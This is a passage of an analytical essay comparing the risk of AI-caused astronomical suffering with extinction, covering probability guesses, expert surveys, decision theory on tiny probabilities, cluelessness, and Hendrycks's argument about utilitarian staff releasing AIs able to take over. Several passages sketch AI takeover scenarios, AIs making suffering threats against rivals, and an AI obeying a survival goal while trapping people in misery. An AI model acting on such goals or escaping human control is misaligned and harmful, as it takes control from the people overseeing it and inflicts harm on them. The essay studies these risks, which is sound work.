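With a D of 1,000 and a 50% chance of reaching the peak, trying is worthwhile only if the chance of the pit is below 0.05%. The commenter's rule is therefore too mild, because if the pit is that deep, the plain can be preferable even when the pit is less likely than the peak.

Someone else in the discussion objected that the plain should not count as zero, because the end of humanity is itself a terrible loss. If the plain is as bad as the peak is good, the acceptable chance of the pit rises from 0.05% to about 0.1%. A shallower pit would raise the acceptable chance much more.

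The landscape picture helps explain the worry, but it can't be used to estimate the risk, because nobody knows how outcomes vary among AI designs close to the best one. Most of those designs might turn out well, with only minor faults, while a few lead to vast suffering. Designers also don't have to get everything right on the first try. They can test systems and correct them, although a test might miss the one error that matters.

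Treating AI without human-like values as the safe choice also has a problem. Systems trained on human writing may already have some such values, in which case giving up on alignment would not remove them.

One participant suggested preventing the worst outcomes by working out what suffering is and explaining it to the AI, which would be easier than explaining everything people value. That would still require a theory of consciousness. It also conflicts with Yudkowsky's advice to leave descriptions of fates worse than death out of an AI's goals.

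### Why the worst outcomes may be rare

The person who drew the map of scenarios gives priority to preventing suffering, but still considers extremely good outcomes much more likely than extremely bad ones, because people want the good ones and a future civilisation would bring them about intentionally. The very bad ones require things to go wrong in very specific ways. He thinks most views about the relative odds of moderately good and moderately bad outcomes are defensible, including that they are equally likely.

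This argument is strongest when beings with decent values are in control, but the first step of the chain assumes they have lost control. In that case, people are protected because most goals an AI might end up with have nothing to do with suffering.

Some routes to a bad future look like a single failure but require several things to happen together, as good futures do. For a threat to end in suffering, an agent must have a rival that cares about suffering, threaten it, and commit to carrying out the threat. The rival must then refuse, and the two must fail to reach a last-minute bargain. If each of these five conditions has a 50% chance once the earlier ones hold, all five hold about 3% of the time.

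The critics' case also has gaps. "Very specific" describes the worst imaginable outcome, in which an AI arranges matter to produce as much suffering as possible. Far less suffering than that could still be astronomical, and it might only require an AI to use minds that feel pain as workers because they need the fewest resources. If such minds do turn out to be the most efficient workers, an indifferent AI would be dangerous by default. Nobody knows whether they will, and the answer would change the second probability more than any other single fact.

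### The published guesses

Very few people have put a number on the chance of astronomical suffering. The plainest comparison with extinction comes from the 2017 discussion. One participant claimed that an s-risk could be over a million times worse than an ordinary existential risk without being a million times less probable, and asked why everyone shouldn't work on s-risks. Someone replied with a guess that s-risks were about 100 times less probable, and that the available ways of reducing them were perhaps a tenth as effective.

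Together, these guesses mean that the same effort would achieve about a thousandth as much, measured in probability. The reply accepted that someone who believed the figure of a million should worry mainly about s-risks, but it rejected that figure. It also doubted most of the scenarios in the talk, and considered only conflict and causes nobody has thought of yet at all likely to lead an AI to deliberately maximise suffering.

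A post written after the release of GPT-4 in 2023 gave a higher guess of 0.1–10% for the period until shortly after the first superintelligence. Its author thought that several AIs were about 90% likely to become powerful at around the same time, and that s-risks were 1–10% as likely as that. Multiplying these gives 0.9–9%, a narrower range than the final guess. The author reasoned that one failure of coordination can start a war between AIs. But a war would not necessarily be an s-risk, because the losing side might simply be destroyed.

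If the chance of an extinction-type catastrophe is 10%, the 2017 reply implies a 0.1% chance of an s-risk, the bottom of the later 0.1–10% range. DiGiovanni gives no number but writes that the worst s-risks seem much less likely than extinction. Even the person who gave the 0.1–10% range thought extinction was arguably somewhat more likely than a lasting state of mass suffering. There is some agreement, including among people who want more work on s-risks, that extinction is more likely, but very little agreement on how much more likely.

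When a reader asked whether anyone had assigned probabilities to the map of scenarios, its creator answered that nobody had done so "in any principled way". He thought the exact probabilities rarely decided what people did. Someone with a strongly suffering-focused view would act on a very small chance, while someone who weighs happiness and suffering equally would need a large one. That may explain why so few people have tried to estimate the probabilities.

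The estimates that made headlines in 2026 were about extinction. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026), Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, put the chance that AI will cause human extinction within a decade at more than 10%. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) quotes the objection that people who offer such figures are just reporting a "gut feeling". Every estimate of astronomical suffering is also a gut feeling, and fewer people have made one.

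### What surveys of experts ask

Surveys of AI researchers look more solid because thousands of people have answered them. Their questions don't separate suffering from extinction, however.

The earlier surveys asked researchers to divide 100% among five long-term effects of machines that match or outperform humans, ranging from "extremely good (e.g. rapid growth in human flourishing)" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a 2019 survey of 296 researchers that used the same "extremely bad" category. Later surveys in the series run by the research group AI Impacts added a question about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" (quoted in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, 2026).

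| Survey taken in | Outcome in the question | Median answer |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Extremely bad, with extinction as the example | 2% |
| 2022 | Extremely bad, with extinction as the example | 5% |
| 2023 | Extinction, or permanent and severe disempowerment | 5% |
| 2024 | Extinction, or permanent and severe disempowerment | 10% |

The latest figures are from December 2024, though AI Impacts did not publish them until September 2026. The mean answer was 18.3%, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article in the Hungarian financial press. When AI Impacts combined three versions of the question, 51% of researchers gave a chance of at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

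Researchers who all answer 10% could mean different things. One might assign the whole 10% to extinction. Another might assign 5% to extinction and 5% to a comfortable life under machine rule. A third might assign 1% to extinction and 9% to permanent mass misery.

The figure also doesn't set an upper limit on the chance of astronomical suffering. A future in which people stayed in charge and ran trillions of miserable digital workers would not count as human extinction or disempowerment. The "extremely bad" category could include that future, but respondents may not think of it because the only example given is "human extinction".

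In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, their peer-reviewed 2025 account of the 2023 survey, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues found that 68% of researchers thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones. Of these optimists, 48% still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. Depending on how the question was worded, 38% to 51% of all respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction.

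Wording made a much bigger difference to another question. Researchers in the 2024 survey gave an even chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When asked when machines could take over every occupation, they gave 2098, which is 56 years later, even though the two events are nearly the same. Wording might matter even more for a question about astronomical suffering, which most respondents would never have considered before.

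The sample matters as well. AI Impacts sent its 2024 invitation to 19,874 addresses, received 2,052 responses and analysed 1,580 of them. Portfolio adds that researchers at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences from which the survey drew its names. The audience at the Harvard event was not a random sample, since its members had chosen to spend an evening on AI and extinction. Before the discussion began, they gave a median of about 50%, compared with 5% in the 2023 survey, which asked a slightly different question.

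Experienced forecasters also disagree. In one tournament with both forecasters and subject experts, estimates of the chance of AI-caused extinction by 2100 ranged from about one in a million at the 5th percentile to 37% at the 95th, even excluding the seven people who answered zero.

Some critics object to treating AI researchers as experts on this question, since someone can know how to build a system without knowing what it will do to society. Grace and colleagues partly agree, and describe their survey respondents as experts in AI research, not forecasting. They offer the answers as one piece of evidence.

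Newer surveys cover other kinds of harm. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts about 24 risks, giving more than a million deaths or a loss of over $100 billion as examples of a catastrophe. The experts thought 18 of the 24 had more than a 10% chance of causing one by 2030 if nothing changed. A financial crash could meet that standard without anyone being tortured, and a data centre full of suffering programs might not meet it, because it might cause no deaths or financial losses. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, based on a survey in May and June 2026, includes questions about cybercrime losses and about large economies becoming authoritarian. The questions about authoritarianism are relevant to who might control a powerful AI, but not to what that person would do with it.

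A better survey would ask about each of the three steps separately and specify how many beings would suffer, how badly and for how long. AI researchers could offer informed opinions on the first step. The other two depend on whether machines can suffer and on what a superintelligence would find useful. Even the specialists in Caviola and Saad's survey disagreed about whether digital minds would be mostly happy or mostly miserable.

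## How should a small chance of an enormous harm be weighed?

Someone who puts the probability of astronomical suffering at only 0.2% can still conclude that preventing it matters more than anything else, because the harm would be so large that its expected value outweighs that of other harms. If an outcome is a million times worse than extinction and 100 times less likely, its expected harm is 10,000 times that of extinction. The two would be equal only if the outcome were a million times less likely than extinction.

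A participant in the 2017 online discussion made this argument. The guesses in the reply imply that work on s-risks changes probability only a thousandth as much as the same effort put into the alternative. That alone doesn't refute the argument, because if the figure of a million is right, work on s-risks still does a thousand times more good.

### Is it really a million times worse?

Few people are certain that mass suffering would be a million times worse than extinction. They are more likely to be unsure, and to get a figure like that by averaging over several possibilities. It is easy to do this wrongly. Take two equally likely hypotheses, A and B, and score how bad each outcome is:

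| | Suffering | Extinction | Suffering ÷ extinction | Extinction ÷ suffering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2,000,000 | 1 | 2,000,000 | 1/2,000,000 |
| B | 1 | 2,000,000 | 1/2,000,000 | 2,000,000 |
| Average | 1,000,000.5 | 1,000,000.5 | About 1,000,000 | About 1,000,000 |

Averaging the ratios makes suffering and extinction each a million times worse than the other, which is impossible. Philosophers call this the two-envelopes problem. Expected value instead compares the average scores, which are equal. The reply in the 2017 discussion made the same point, that a 50% chance that an s-risk is two million times worse doesn't make it a million times worse in expectation.

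Comparing the average scores only makes sense if a point means the same thing under A and B. When the hypotheses disagree about facts, such as how many minds the future will hold, a shared unit is easy to find. For example, one person's year of a particular kind of headache is equally bad however many other people have it.

When moral views disagree, the choice of unit can decide how much worse one harm is than another. Suppose that mass suffering would create as many tormented lives as extinction would prevent happy ones. On one view, a tormented life is as bad as a happy life is good, and on another it is a million times as bad. I think the two views are equally likely to be right. If a happy life is worth one point on both views, mass suffering is on average about 500,000 times as bad as extinction. If a tormented life is worth minus one point on both views, each happy life prevented by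 extinction is a loss of about half a point on average, so mass suffering is only about twice as bad.

To choose between these answers, we need to measure happiness and agony against something that both views value equally, such as relief from an hour of toothache. The first answer is right if the views then disagree only about agony, and the second is right if they disagree only about happiness. Many suffering-focused writers claim that creating happiness matters less than other people think, rather than that agony hurts more, which supports the second answer.

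The 2017 reply gave a more than 25% chance that good experiences can be produced as efficiently as bad ones. If we use a tormented life as the unit, and there is a 25% chance that losing a happy life is as bad as creating a tormented one, then suffering is at most four times worse than extinction. Under the reply's other guesses, work to prevent extinction would then do at least 250 times more good than work to prevent suffering.

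### Pascal's wager and Pascal's mugging

The seventeenth-century mathematician Blaise Pascal argued that it is rational to believe in God even if God probably doesn't exist. Belief requires a finite sacrifice and heaven would be an infinite reward, so any chance of heaven justifies the sacrifice. In a modern variation called Pascal's mugging, a stranger asks Pascal for money and promises him an enormous return. In the version in the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Non-Negligible*, the stranger asks for $100 and promises an infinite sum tomorrow. Since Pascal can't be completely certain that the stranger is lying, the expected gain seems to exceed $100.

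The trick works even if the promised sum is finite. Suppose Pascal thinks there is one chance in 10^15 that the stranger will pay. A promise of $10^18 is then worth $1,000 on average. If Pascal lowers the chance to one in 10^20, the stranger can promise $10^23, which is also worth $1,000 on average.

Pascal could answer that the probability of payment should fall at least as fast as the promised amount grows, since people who can pay $10^23 are much rarer than people who can pay $200. A mugger then couldn't persuade him just by promising more. This answer is less convincing for s-risks, because the large numbers there come from estimates of stars and energy rather than from someone's promise, and doubling the number of stars would not halve the probability of suffering around them.

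But the mugging still shows a danger in the expected-value argument. If huge stakes can make up for any lack of evidence, a warning that an AI will torture 10^40 minds should count for more than a warning that it will torture 10^30, even if no one has a reason for either number.

The Center for Reducing Suffering accepts that ignoring extremely unlikely events may be the only sane policy, though it finds any particular cut-off somewhat arbitrary. But it argues that s-risks are not that unlikely. They could arise in many ways, so the danger from animal farming or dictatorship would remain even if digital minds were proved impossible. Cruelty, indifference and nature have all caused mass suffering before. New technology could add causes that nobody has foreseen, and the future population could be very large.

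These are good reasons to expect suffering to continue on a large scale. They are weaker reasons to expect astronomical suffering, because without digital minds, suffering could reach that scale only if people or animals spread across many stars. Still, factory farms are some evidence for the concern, whereas the threat in Pascal's mugging rests only on the mugger's word.

The reply also leaves open how much difference one person can make. A 0.2% risk may deserve attention even though a single donor has only a one-in-a-trillion chance of preventing the disaster. *Summary: Tiny Probabilities and the Value of the Far Future* describes the philosopher Petra Kosonen's answer. Suppose an asteroid is approaching and we have many cheap defences, each with a small chance of working. Launching enough of them would almost certainly save us, but someone who ignores small chances would launch none. Kosonen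 concludes that we may have to consider what everyone can achieve together.

A reader of the summary objected that a utilitarian has to compare the options she has, which don't include other people's choices. I think the objection holds for individual donors, but a government or a large foundation can pay for many defences by itself. Kosonen estimates that spending $1 billion on AI safety would reduce the risk of extinction by at least 1 in 100,000, assuming that the risk is 0.1% and that the money removes a hundredth of it. Removing a hundredth of a 0.2% s-risk would be a reduction of 1 in 50,000.

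Whether that is too small to count depends on the cut-off. The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon proposed 1 in 10,000, the chance that a 56-year-old would die on a given day, a risk most people ignore. His contemporary Condorcet proposed 1 in 144,768. Both of the reductions above fall below Buffon's cut-off but above Condorcet's.

### The devil's offers

Tarsney (2026), in *Small Probabilities and High Stakes*, asks whether there is any limit to what one should give up to avoid a tiny chance of an astronomically large loss. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, use a story about a dying man to show that either answer is hard to defend.

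The man has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket worth ten years that has a 99.9% chance of working. The man accepts, and the devil then offers a ticket worth a hundred years, with a 0.1% lower chance of working. After 50,000 such trades, the man has a ticket for 10^50,000 years with less than one chance in 10^21 of working, and he dies that night.

The puzzle also works with suffering:

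| Step | Years of suffering | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 2 | 100 | 99.8% |
| 10 | 10 billion | 99.0% |
| 1,000 | 10^1,000 | 36.8% |
| 50,000 | 10^50,000 | Less than 1 in 10^21 |

Each step seems worse than the one before, because it has ten times as much suffering and is only slightly less likely. But if each step is worse than the last, then step 50,000 is worse than step 0, and we should accept a guaranteed year of suffering to avoid a less than one in 10^21 chance of far more suffering.

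Beckstead and Thomas call a rule that accepts this conclusion "reckless", and many other philosophers call it "fanatical". A "timid" rule avoids the conclusion by treating some step as no worse than the one before, however much suffering we add to it. The remaining option is to deny that if C is worse than B and B is worse than A, then C must be worse than A. Beckstead and Thomas don't favour this option, and they find the other two troubling as well.

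### Accepting tiny chances

*In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2022) defends the reckless side. Wilkinson imagines a donor with $2,000 to give away. The money could buy mosquito nets that are certain to save one life, or pay for research into running minds on positronium, an exotic form of matter. The research has perhaps one chance in 10^100 of leading to infinitely many blissful lives. Expected value favours the research, a conclusion that seems wrong even to Wilkinson.

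But he doesn't trust that reaction, because people handle small probabilities badly. In one study, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence when the chance of a false match was 1 in 100 as when it was 1 in 1,000,000. In another, people would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss.

There is also an argument for fanaticism that doesn't assume expected value. Kosonen, in *Expected Value Fanaticism*, explains it with happy lives, but it works equally well with torment. Suppose we must choose between certain torment for one person and a 28% chance of torment for four. On a distant planet that we cannot affect, the number of people in torment will be 0, 1, 2 or 3, with probabilities of 28%, 24%, 24% and 24%. One random event settles what happens in both places, and our gamble goes wrong exactly when the planet has no victims. The total number of victims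 then has these probabilities:

| Victims in both places | If we choose certain torment for one | If we take the gamble |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28% | 24% |
| 2 | 24% | 24% |
| 3 | 24% | 24% |
| 4 | 24% | 28% |

The gamble is clearly worse, because it replaces a 4% chance of one victim with a 4% chance of four. If a planet we can't affect shouldn't influence our choice, the gamble must also be worse when we ignore the planet. If there were a million possible numbers of victims on the planet instead of four, then by the same reasoning, a slightly more than one-in-a-million chance of a million victims would be worse than certain torment for one person. We can make the chance as small as we like by adding more possibilities.

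This is a powerful argument, but the principle about distant places can't hold for every gamble. Kosonen shows that applying it to gambles with infinitely many possible outcomes contradicts the rule that better chances of better outcomes make a better gamble. A defender of fanaticism therefore has to restrict the principle to gambles with finitely many outcomes.

Reckless rules also cause problems when outcomes can be infinite. Beckstead and Thomas argue that, on very weak further assumptions, a reckless person must prefer any chance of an infinite reward to any finite reward. Applied to harms, the same reasoning would make any chance of endless torment matter more than any finite amount of suffering. An AI with a finite supply of energy could presumably cause only finite suffering, so the reckless rule that ranks s-risks above extinction might also rank the risk of an eternal hell above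 s-risks from AI.

Another defence of expected value is that it works well over many decisions. The philosopher Bradley Monton objects that a person has only one life, which is too short for rare gains to average out. Wilkinson replies that countless people make moral decisions, so even unlikely gains eventually occur across all their decisions. Zhao, in *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value*, argues that all but the most risk-averse people would prefer to maximise expected value consistently across a long series of choices.

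Averages become reliable only over many gambles that are largely independent. If a thousand charities try to prevent the same AI catastrophe, their gambles are not independent, because they all fail together if it happens. The argument from long-run averages is therefore weaker for s-risks than for road safety.

### Ignoring tiny chances

Monton would ignore outcomes whose probability is below some threshold, and he considers the choice of threshold "subjective within reason". He calls this Nicolausian discounting, after the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli, who suggested it in a letter of 1714. In the simplest version, which outcomes we ignore depends on how finely we describe the future. A 1-in-1,000 chance of astronomical suffering may be above the threshold, but if we divide it into a thousand equally likely scenarios, each has a one-in-a-million chance and we might ignore them all.

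Beckstead and Thomas describe a better version called tail discounting. It ranks the possible outcomes from worst to best and ignores both extremes, except to break ties. If the threshold is 0.1% and the chance of astronomical suffering is 0.2%, the rule ignores the worst half of that 0.2% and still counts the milder half.

Tail discounting therefore treats extinction and s-risks differently. Kosonen argues that extinction is probably not in either tail, since both better and worse futures are likely enough to count. But the futures worse than extinction include s-risks, and the rule removes the most extreme of these first. Someone who uses the rule to escape Pascal's mugger may still have reason to prevent extinction, while ignoring the worst things an AI could do.

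Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, points out a related problem. People who ignore an unlikely state of the world become indifferent to how bad its outcomes are. If the chance is small enough, they have no preference between a risk of extinction and an equal risk of universal torment.

Tail discounting gives its strangest results near the threshold. Suppose we can remove a chance just above the threshold that one person is tormented, but only by accepting a chance just below it that 10^80 people are. Under tail discounting, we should make this trade, however close together the two chances are. Beckstead and Thomas consider this untenable.

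Small chances also add up. A civilisation that takes a one-in-a-million risk of catastrophe a million times has about a 63% chance of at least one catastrophe. Pruss (2022) suggests applying the threshold to whole policies instead of individual decisions, so that repeated risks are counted together. That would address this case, but someone would still have to decide which choices belong to the same policy.

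*Probability discounting and money pumps* (Kosonen 2024) shows that people who discount small probabilities can lose money through a series of trades, each of which they consider acceptable. Cibinel (2023) argues that any precise way of discounting either leads to fanatical verdicts of its own or makes preferences circular. A person with circular preferences would pay to swap A for B, B for C and then C for A, and end up where they started with less money.

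### Capping the harm

The other main way to be timid is to limit how bad an outcome can be. Each additional victim adds less to the total badness than the last, and the total never passes the limit. A mugger could not exploit someone with this view by raising the number of victims in the threat, and a low enough limit would also keep s-risks from dominating every decision.

But a cap is hard to believe in when the harm is agony. Beckstead and Thomas doubt that additional years of a bad life become any less bad. Suppose that 10^10 years of misery already bring us very close to the limit, and someone tosses a coin:

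| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Option 1 | 10^10 years of misery | An hour of happiness |
| Option 2 | 10^80 years of misery | An hour and one second of happiness |

The misery if the coin lands heads is already near the limit, so the additional 10^80 years hardly count, and the extra second of happiness can make Option 2 better. This problem arises at a probability of 50%, unlike the problems with thresholds.

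A cap on total suffering also makes the importance of present choices depend on the distant past. Wilkinson, adapting an older objection from population ethics, argues that people who reject fanaticism may need to study ancient Egypt before they can decide what to do. With a cap, they would also need to know whether insects feel pain. If insects do, hundreds of millions of years of their deaths may already have brought the total close to the cap, and preventing torture today would then have almost no value.

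I find the reckless conclusion hard to accept, but the argument about s-risks needs it only if the probabilities are extremely small. If the true chance of astronomical suffering is one in a trillion, supporters have to defend something close to fanaticism. At one in 500, they mainly have to show that they can reduce the risk, since societies already spend money on reducing much smaller risks, such as the chance that a particular flight will crash.

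### Which actions reduce the risk?

People often can't tell whether an action makes astronomical suffering less likely, though we have assumed so far that they can. Alignment research, for example, might increase near-miss risk before reducing it, as in Tomasik's hump-shaped curve. The effect of spreading concern about suffering is also uncertain. In the 2017 discussion, one participant argued that civilisations which hate suffering attract most of the threats to create it, so adding another such civilisation could make matters worse. Another participant thought it equally plausible that such civilisations would reduce suffering overall.

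Philosophers call this problem cluelessness. Hilary Greaves (2016) separated an easy form of it from a hard one. In the easy form, crossing the road may delay a driver and change which child he later conceives, and that child could become a tyrant or a great doctor. We have no more reason to expect one than the other, so the possibilities cancel out. In the hard form, we have reasons on both sides and no reliable way to weigh them.

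Suppose a campaign would reduce the chance of an s-risk by between one and three in a million through better regulation, and increase it by between one and three in a million by provoking threats. The net effect could be anywhere from a two-in-a-million reduction to a two-in-a-million increase. If the s-risk would involve 10^15 tormented lives, the campaign could, on average, prevent up to two billion of them or add up to two billion. Larger stakes don't strengthen the case for the campaign, because they increase the possible harm along with the possible benefit.

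A standard expected-value calculation requires a single probability within those ranges. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists imprecise probabilities among the four major challenges to expected utility theory. Under one permissive rule for such cases, an option is acceptable unless some alternative is better on every reasonable set of probabilities. Andreas Mogensen (2021) applied this rule to charity and concluded that the long-term effects of donations may prevent us from ranking even malaria nets above granting wishes to sick children. The same rule would permit both running the campaign and doing nothing.

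DiGiovanni, who wrote the introduction to s-risks described earlier, argued in a series of essays in 2025 that people are unaware of many of the ways their actions could matter and understand others only vaguely. Nobody in 1900 could have estimated the probability of a flaw in a reward model. This makes the problem harder, because if the most important effects of today's work are equally hard to imagine, a calculation that covers only the known effects may show a net benefit where there is a net harm, or the reverse.

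One reply is to use a best guess anyway. If the evidence slightly favours the campaign, expected value supports it, and people often bet on slight advantages. But they usually find out whether they were right and can improve. Nobody has ever received feedback on a forecast about astronomical suffering, so a slight lean in either direction may reflect little more than the forecaster's mood.

Another reply is to keep civilisation going until somebody knows more. A participant in the 2017 discussion argued that a well-designed AI could take its time studying these questions, and could act on what it learned if it found that humanity's survival increases suffering. An opponent answered that this is reasonable for someone with moderate moral uncertainty, but not for someone who is sure that only suffering matters, because that person sees one more advanced civilisation as a danger in itself.

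A newer proposal, called bracketing, is to set aside the effects we are clueless about and decide based on the rest. There would still be a reason to provide a malaria net, since it protects a child this year, but very little reason to do most work on s-risks, because nearly all its intended benefits are in the distant future, which bracketing sets aside.

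## What would the argument require people to do?

The organisations that work on s-risks reject the conclusion that people should welcome extinction, or even bring it about. That conclusion can seem to follow if some futures are worse than extinction, because nobody can suffer in a future that never happens. The organisations still need to explain why they reject it, since the third premise of the scale argument seems to lead directly to it.

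### Should anyone welcome extinction?

The conclusion requires believing that all the possible futures together, weighted by their probabilities, are worse than no future. A fatal crash is worse than staying at home, but most people are still right to drive to work. Similarly, one possible future can be worse than extinction while the future as a whole is well worth having.

In their essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Althaus and Gloor compare the future to a lottery in which preventing extinction means buying more tickets. Buying is worthwhile only if the expected ratio of happiness to suffering is higher than the buyer's exchange rate, which corresponds to R, the number of happy lives needed to offset one life of agony. If the future will hold 10,000 happy lives for every life of agony, someone with an R of 100 should buy tickets and someone with an R of a million should not. Althaus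 and Gloor advise the second person to make sure as few tickets as possible lead to astronomical suffering, rather than to burn tickets.

This advice makes sense if the worst futures differ from ordinary ones far more than ordinary ones differ from an empty world. Suppose an ordinary future contains 100 units of suffering, and the worst future contains a million but has only a 0.2% chance. The expected suffering is about 2,100 units, and 2,000 of them come from the worst future. Raising the chance of extinction by one percentage point would remove about 21 units. Cutting the chance of the worst future by a tenth, from 0.2% to 0.18%, would remove about 200 units without requiring anyone to die.

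Extinction would remove all 2,100 units if it were certain, but nobody can guarantee it. A failed attempt could leave behind war, broken institutions and desperate rulers, all of which would make mass suffering more likely.

Human extinction might not end the danger. *Questioning the value of extinction risk reduction* points out that the value of preventing extinction depends on who or what comes next, whether wildlife, aliens or an AI. If an AI kills everyone, it can still build workers that feel pain, and if a plague does, wild animals go on suffering with no one left to help them. The essay still concludes that human survival is good on balance, because very good futures are more likely than very bad ones. That should reassure someone with a moderate R, but not someone who thinks no amount of happiness can outweigh torture.

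One cautious-sounding rule, "maximin", does favour extinction. It requires choosing the action whose worst possible outcome is least bad. Bostrom rejected it because he thought it would require everyone to enjoy themselves as if extinction were imminent, since extinction could happen whatever they did. Sotala and Gloor reply that extinction isn't the worst outcome, so the rule would instead require people to avoid the worst suffering. But maximin, taken literally, ignores probabilities. It would favour certain extinction over a one-in-a-trillion chance of a hellish future, which seems a good reason to reject it.

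### Cooperation, doubt and killing

Althaus and Gloor also want people who prioritise suffering to cooperate closely with people who work to prevent extinction. For example, those working to prevent extinction might have to choose between a project that cuts extinction risk by 10 units but raises s-risk by 5 and one that cuts extinction risk by 9 and doesn't change s-risk. They would give up little by choosing the second project and would help their partners a lot, so they have reason to choose it if they can expect similar favours in return. A group that tried to bring about extinction would get no such favours, and nearly everyone else would try to stop it.

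Moral uncertainty also counts against causing extinction. Someone who is 70% sure that only suffering matters still gives a 30% chance to views on which extinction would be an immense loss, and extinction can't be reversed if those views turn out to be right. But averaging across moral views could still favour extinction, depending on the unit used to compare them. Uncertainty gives much firmer support to preventing torment by means that kill nobody, because almost every view approves of that.

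A simpler reply is that killing eight billion people is wrong whatever it would prevent. Most people accept this, and a suffering-focused view can include it. Strict negative utilitarianism cannot, because its only aim is to minimise suffering. Its critics have long argued that it would require anyone who could kill everyone to do so.

Knutsson (2019), in *The world destruction argument*, replies that traditional utilitarianism has a similar problem, because it implies that killing everyone would be right if they were replaced by beings with slightly higher total well-being. The objection therefore gives little reason to prefer traditional to negative utilitarianism. According to the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to Gustafsson's "Against Negative Utilitarianism"*, the philosopher Johan Gustafsson concedes that many common objections to negative utilitarianism have counterparts that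 apply to traditional utilitarianism. He offers new counterexamples that he thinks apply only to negative utilitarianism, but the *Reply* argues that traditional utilitarianism faces worse ones.

This is a good defence against rival utilitarians, but not against someone who thinks both theories are wrong to permit the killing. In *Exit Duty Generator*, Häyry (2023) instead changes the theory so that its goal is to reduce the frustration of needs, including the need for autonomy and the need not to suffer. As a result, it no longer requires anyone to end all sentient life.

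### Extinction for the sake of happy machines

Knutsson's replacement case was a thought experiment. In September 2026 Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argued in the AI Frontiers essay *Suicidal Compassion* that something like it could happen. He charged that utilitarians at AI companies might risk human extinction to fill the universe with blissful AIs, rather than to prevent suffering.

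The essay argues against total utilitarianism, which adds up everyone's well-being and gives no preference to any species. If AIs could feel more pleasure per watt than humans, the theory implies that they should get the resources. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom have written about such "super-beneficiaries" and discussed a compromise in which the super-beneficiaries would get 99.99% of resources and humans 0.01%. Hendrycks doubts that anyone could control the outcome so precisely. He imagines the public voting to keep humans in charge, and utilitarian employees then releasing AIs able to take over because they believe human control would mean an enormous loss of future happiness.

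The evidence that real people would do this is thin. Hendrycks cites the researcher Andrew Critch, who estimates that about 10% of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because AI would be morally superior, and another 5% because AI would be fitter to survive. These are Critch's own estimates, not survey results. Hendrycks also lists senior employees' ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible, including marriages and a shared house, but acknowledges that none of these people may endorse extinction. According to testimony published by openparliament.ca, the AI researcher David Krueger told a Canadian parliamentary committee that some people in the industry want AI to replace humanity. His testimony is evidence that such views exist, but not that utilitarians with power would act on them.

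Hendrycks's remedies are also open to dispute. He suggests that once AI can do more of its own research, the US government could block utilitarians' influence inside the companies. But letting a government screen employees by their moral philosophy would give it extraordinary power, and many of the people it excluded would be among those most worried about extinction.

Several readers made this last point in *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA’s*, a thread on the Effective Altruism Forum. One reader, who called the movement's concern about extinction almost obsessive, pointed out that a utilitarian might want humans to stay in control because AIs might feel nothing or have more bad experiences than good. Another noted that a misaligned AI would not pursue anyone's well-being, so even someone who wanted happy successors would have to solve alignment first.

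The philosophical objection in the thread was that Hendrycks rejects impartiality because he dislikes its conclusions. One commenter wrote that slave owners would have disliked them too. Hendrycks prefers Eigenism, a theory that people should care more about those they are more closely connected to. Another commenter replied that this could excuse sexism or racism, and that the paper on Eigenism seems to give a family dog about 75% of the moral weight of all strangers from other cultures combined. Hendrycks denies that the theory supports racism. With the dog example, the commenter also objects to a theory because of an unwelcome conclusion, which is what Hendrycks was criticised for doing.

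People who worry about s-risks have their own reason to oppose the plan Hendrycks describes. The plan would fill the universe with minds designed for bliss, and a mistake like the one in MisconfiguredMinds would be enough to make those minds disturbed instead.

### Work that lowers one risk without raising the other

Sotala and Gloor propose that people with different values look for work that nobody has to oppose, because it lowers extinction risk without raising s-risk, lowers s-risk without raising extinction risk, or lowers both.

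Slowing an arms race between developers is one example, because a company afraid of losing has less time to test its systems, and the errors it misses could lead to extinction or suffering. Sotala and Gloor add that political turmoil can break existing agreements and lead to hasty, badly written rules. DiGiovanni also recommends coordination between AI laboratories and better security inside them.

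Another option is to give an AI a fallback goal to pursue if it fails its safety check. A goal of giving people more time to solve alignment would lower both risks, provided that the check works. Sotala and Gloor expect it to be hard to choose safety criteria that people with different values can accept, and to make sure that the fallback takes over when it should and only then.

Preventing extinction can conflict with preventing extreme suffering. Designers who tell an AI to keep humanity alive above all else might prevent extinction, but *AI Doomers Should Raise Hell* notes that the AI could obey while trapping people in an unbearable existence. Disaster shelters raise a milder version of the conflict. *Conflicting effects of existential risk mitigation* describes stocked bunkers from which a small group could emerge after a pandemic. Their descendants might one day settle space, which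 most people would welcome but someone with a very high R would have mixed feelings about.

| Measure | Extinction risk | S-risk |
|---|---|---|
| Slower race between developers | Lower | Lower |
| Fallback goal that buys time | Lower | Lower |
| Research on s-risks | Perhaps slightly lower | Lower |
| General alignment work | Lower | Probably lower, unless near misses become more likely |
| Disaster shelters | Lower | Perhaps slightly higher |
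| AI told to keep people alive at any cost | Lower | Higher |

These entries are judgements, and several could change if we account for our cluelessness about distant effects. DiGiovanni sees an advantage in narrowly targeted work, such as designing AIs that are less prone to destructive conflict, because it has fewer unintended effects. Broader work, such as making political institutions more stable, could improve a wider range of futures but could have more side effects.

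### The policy proposals of 2026

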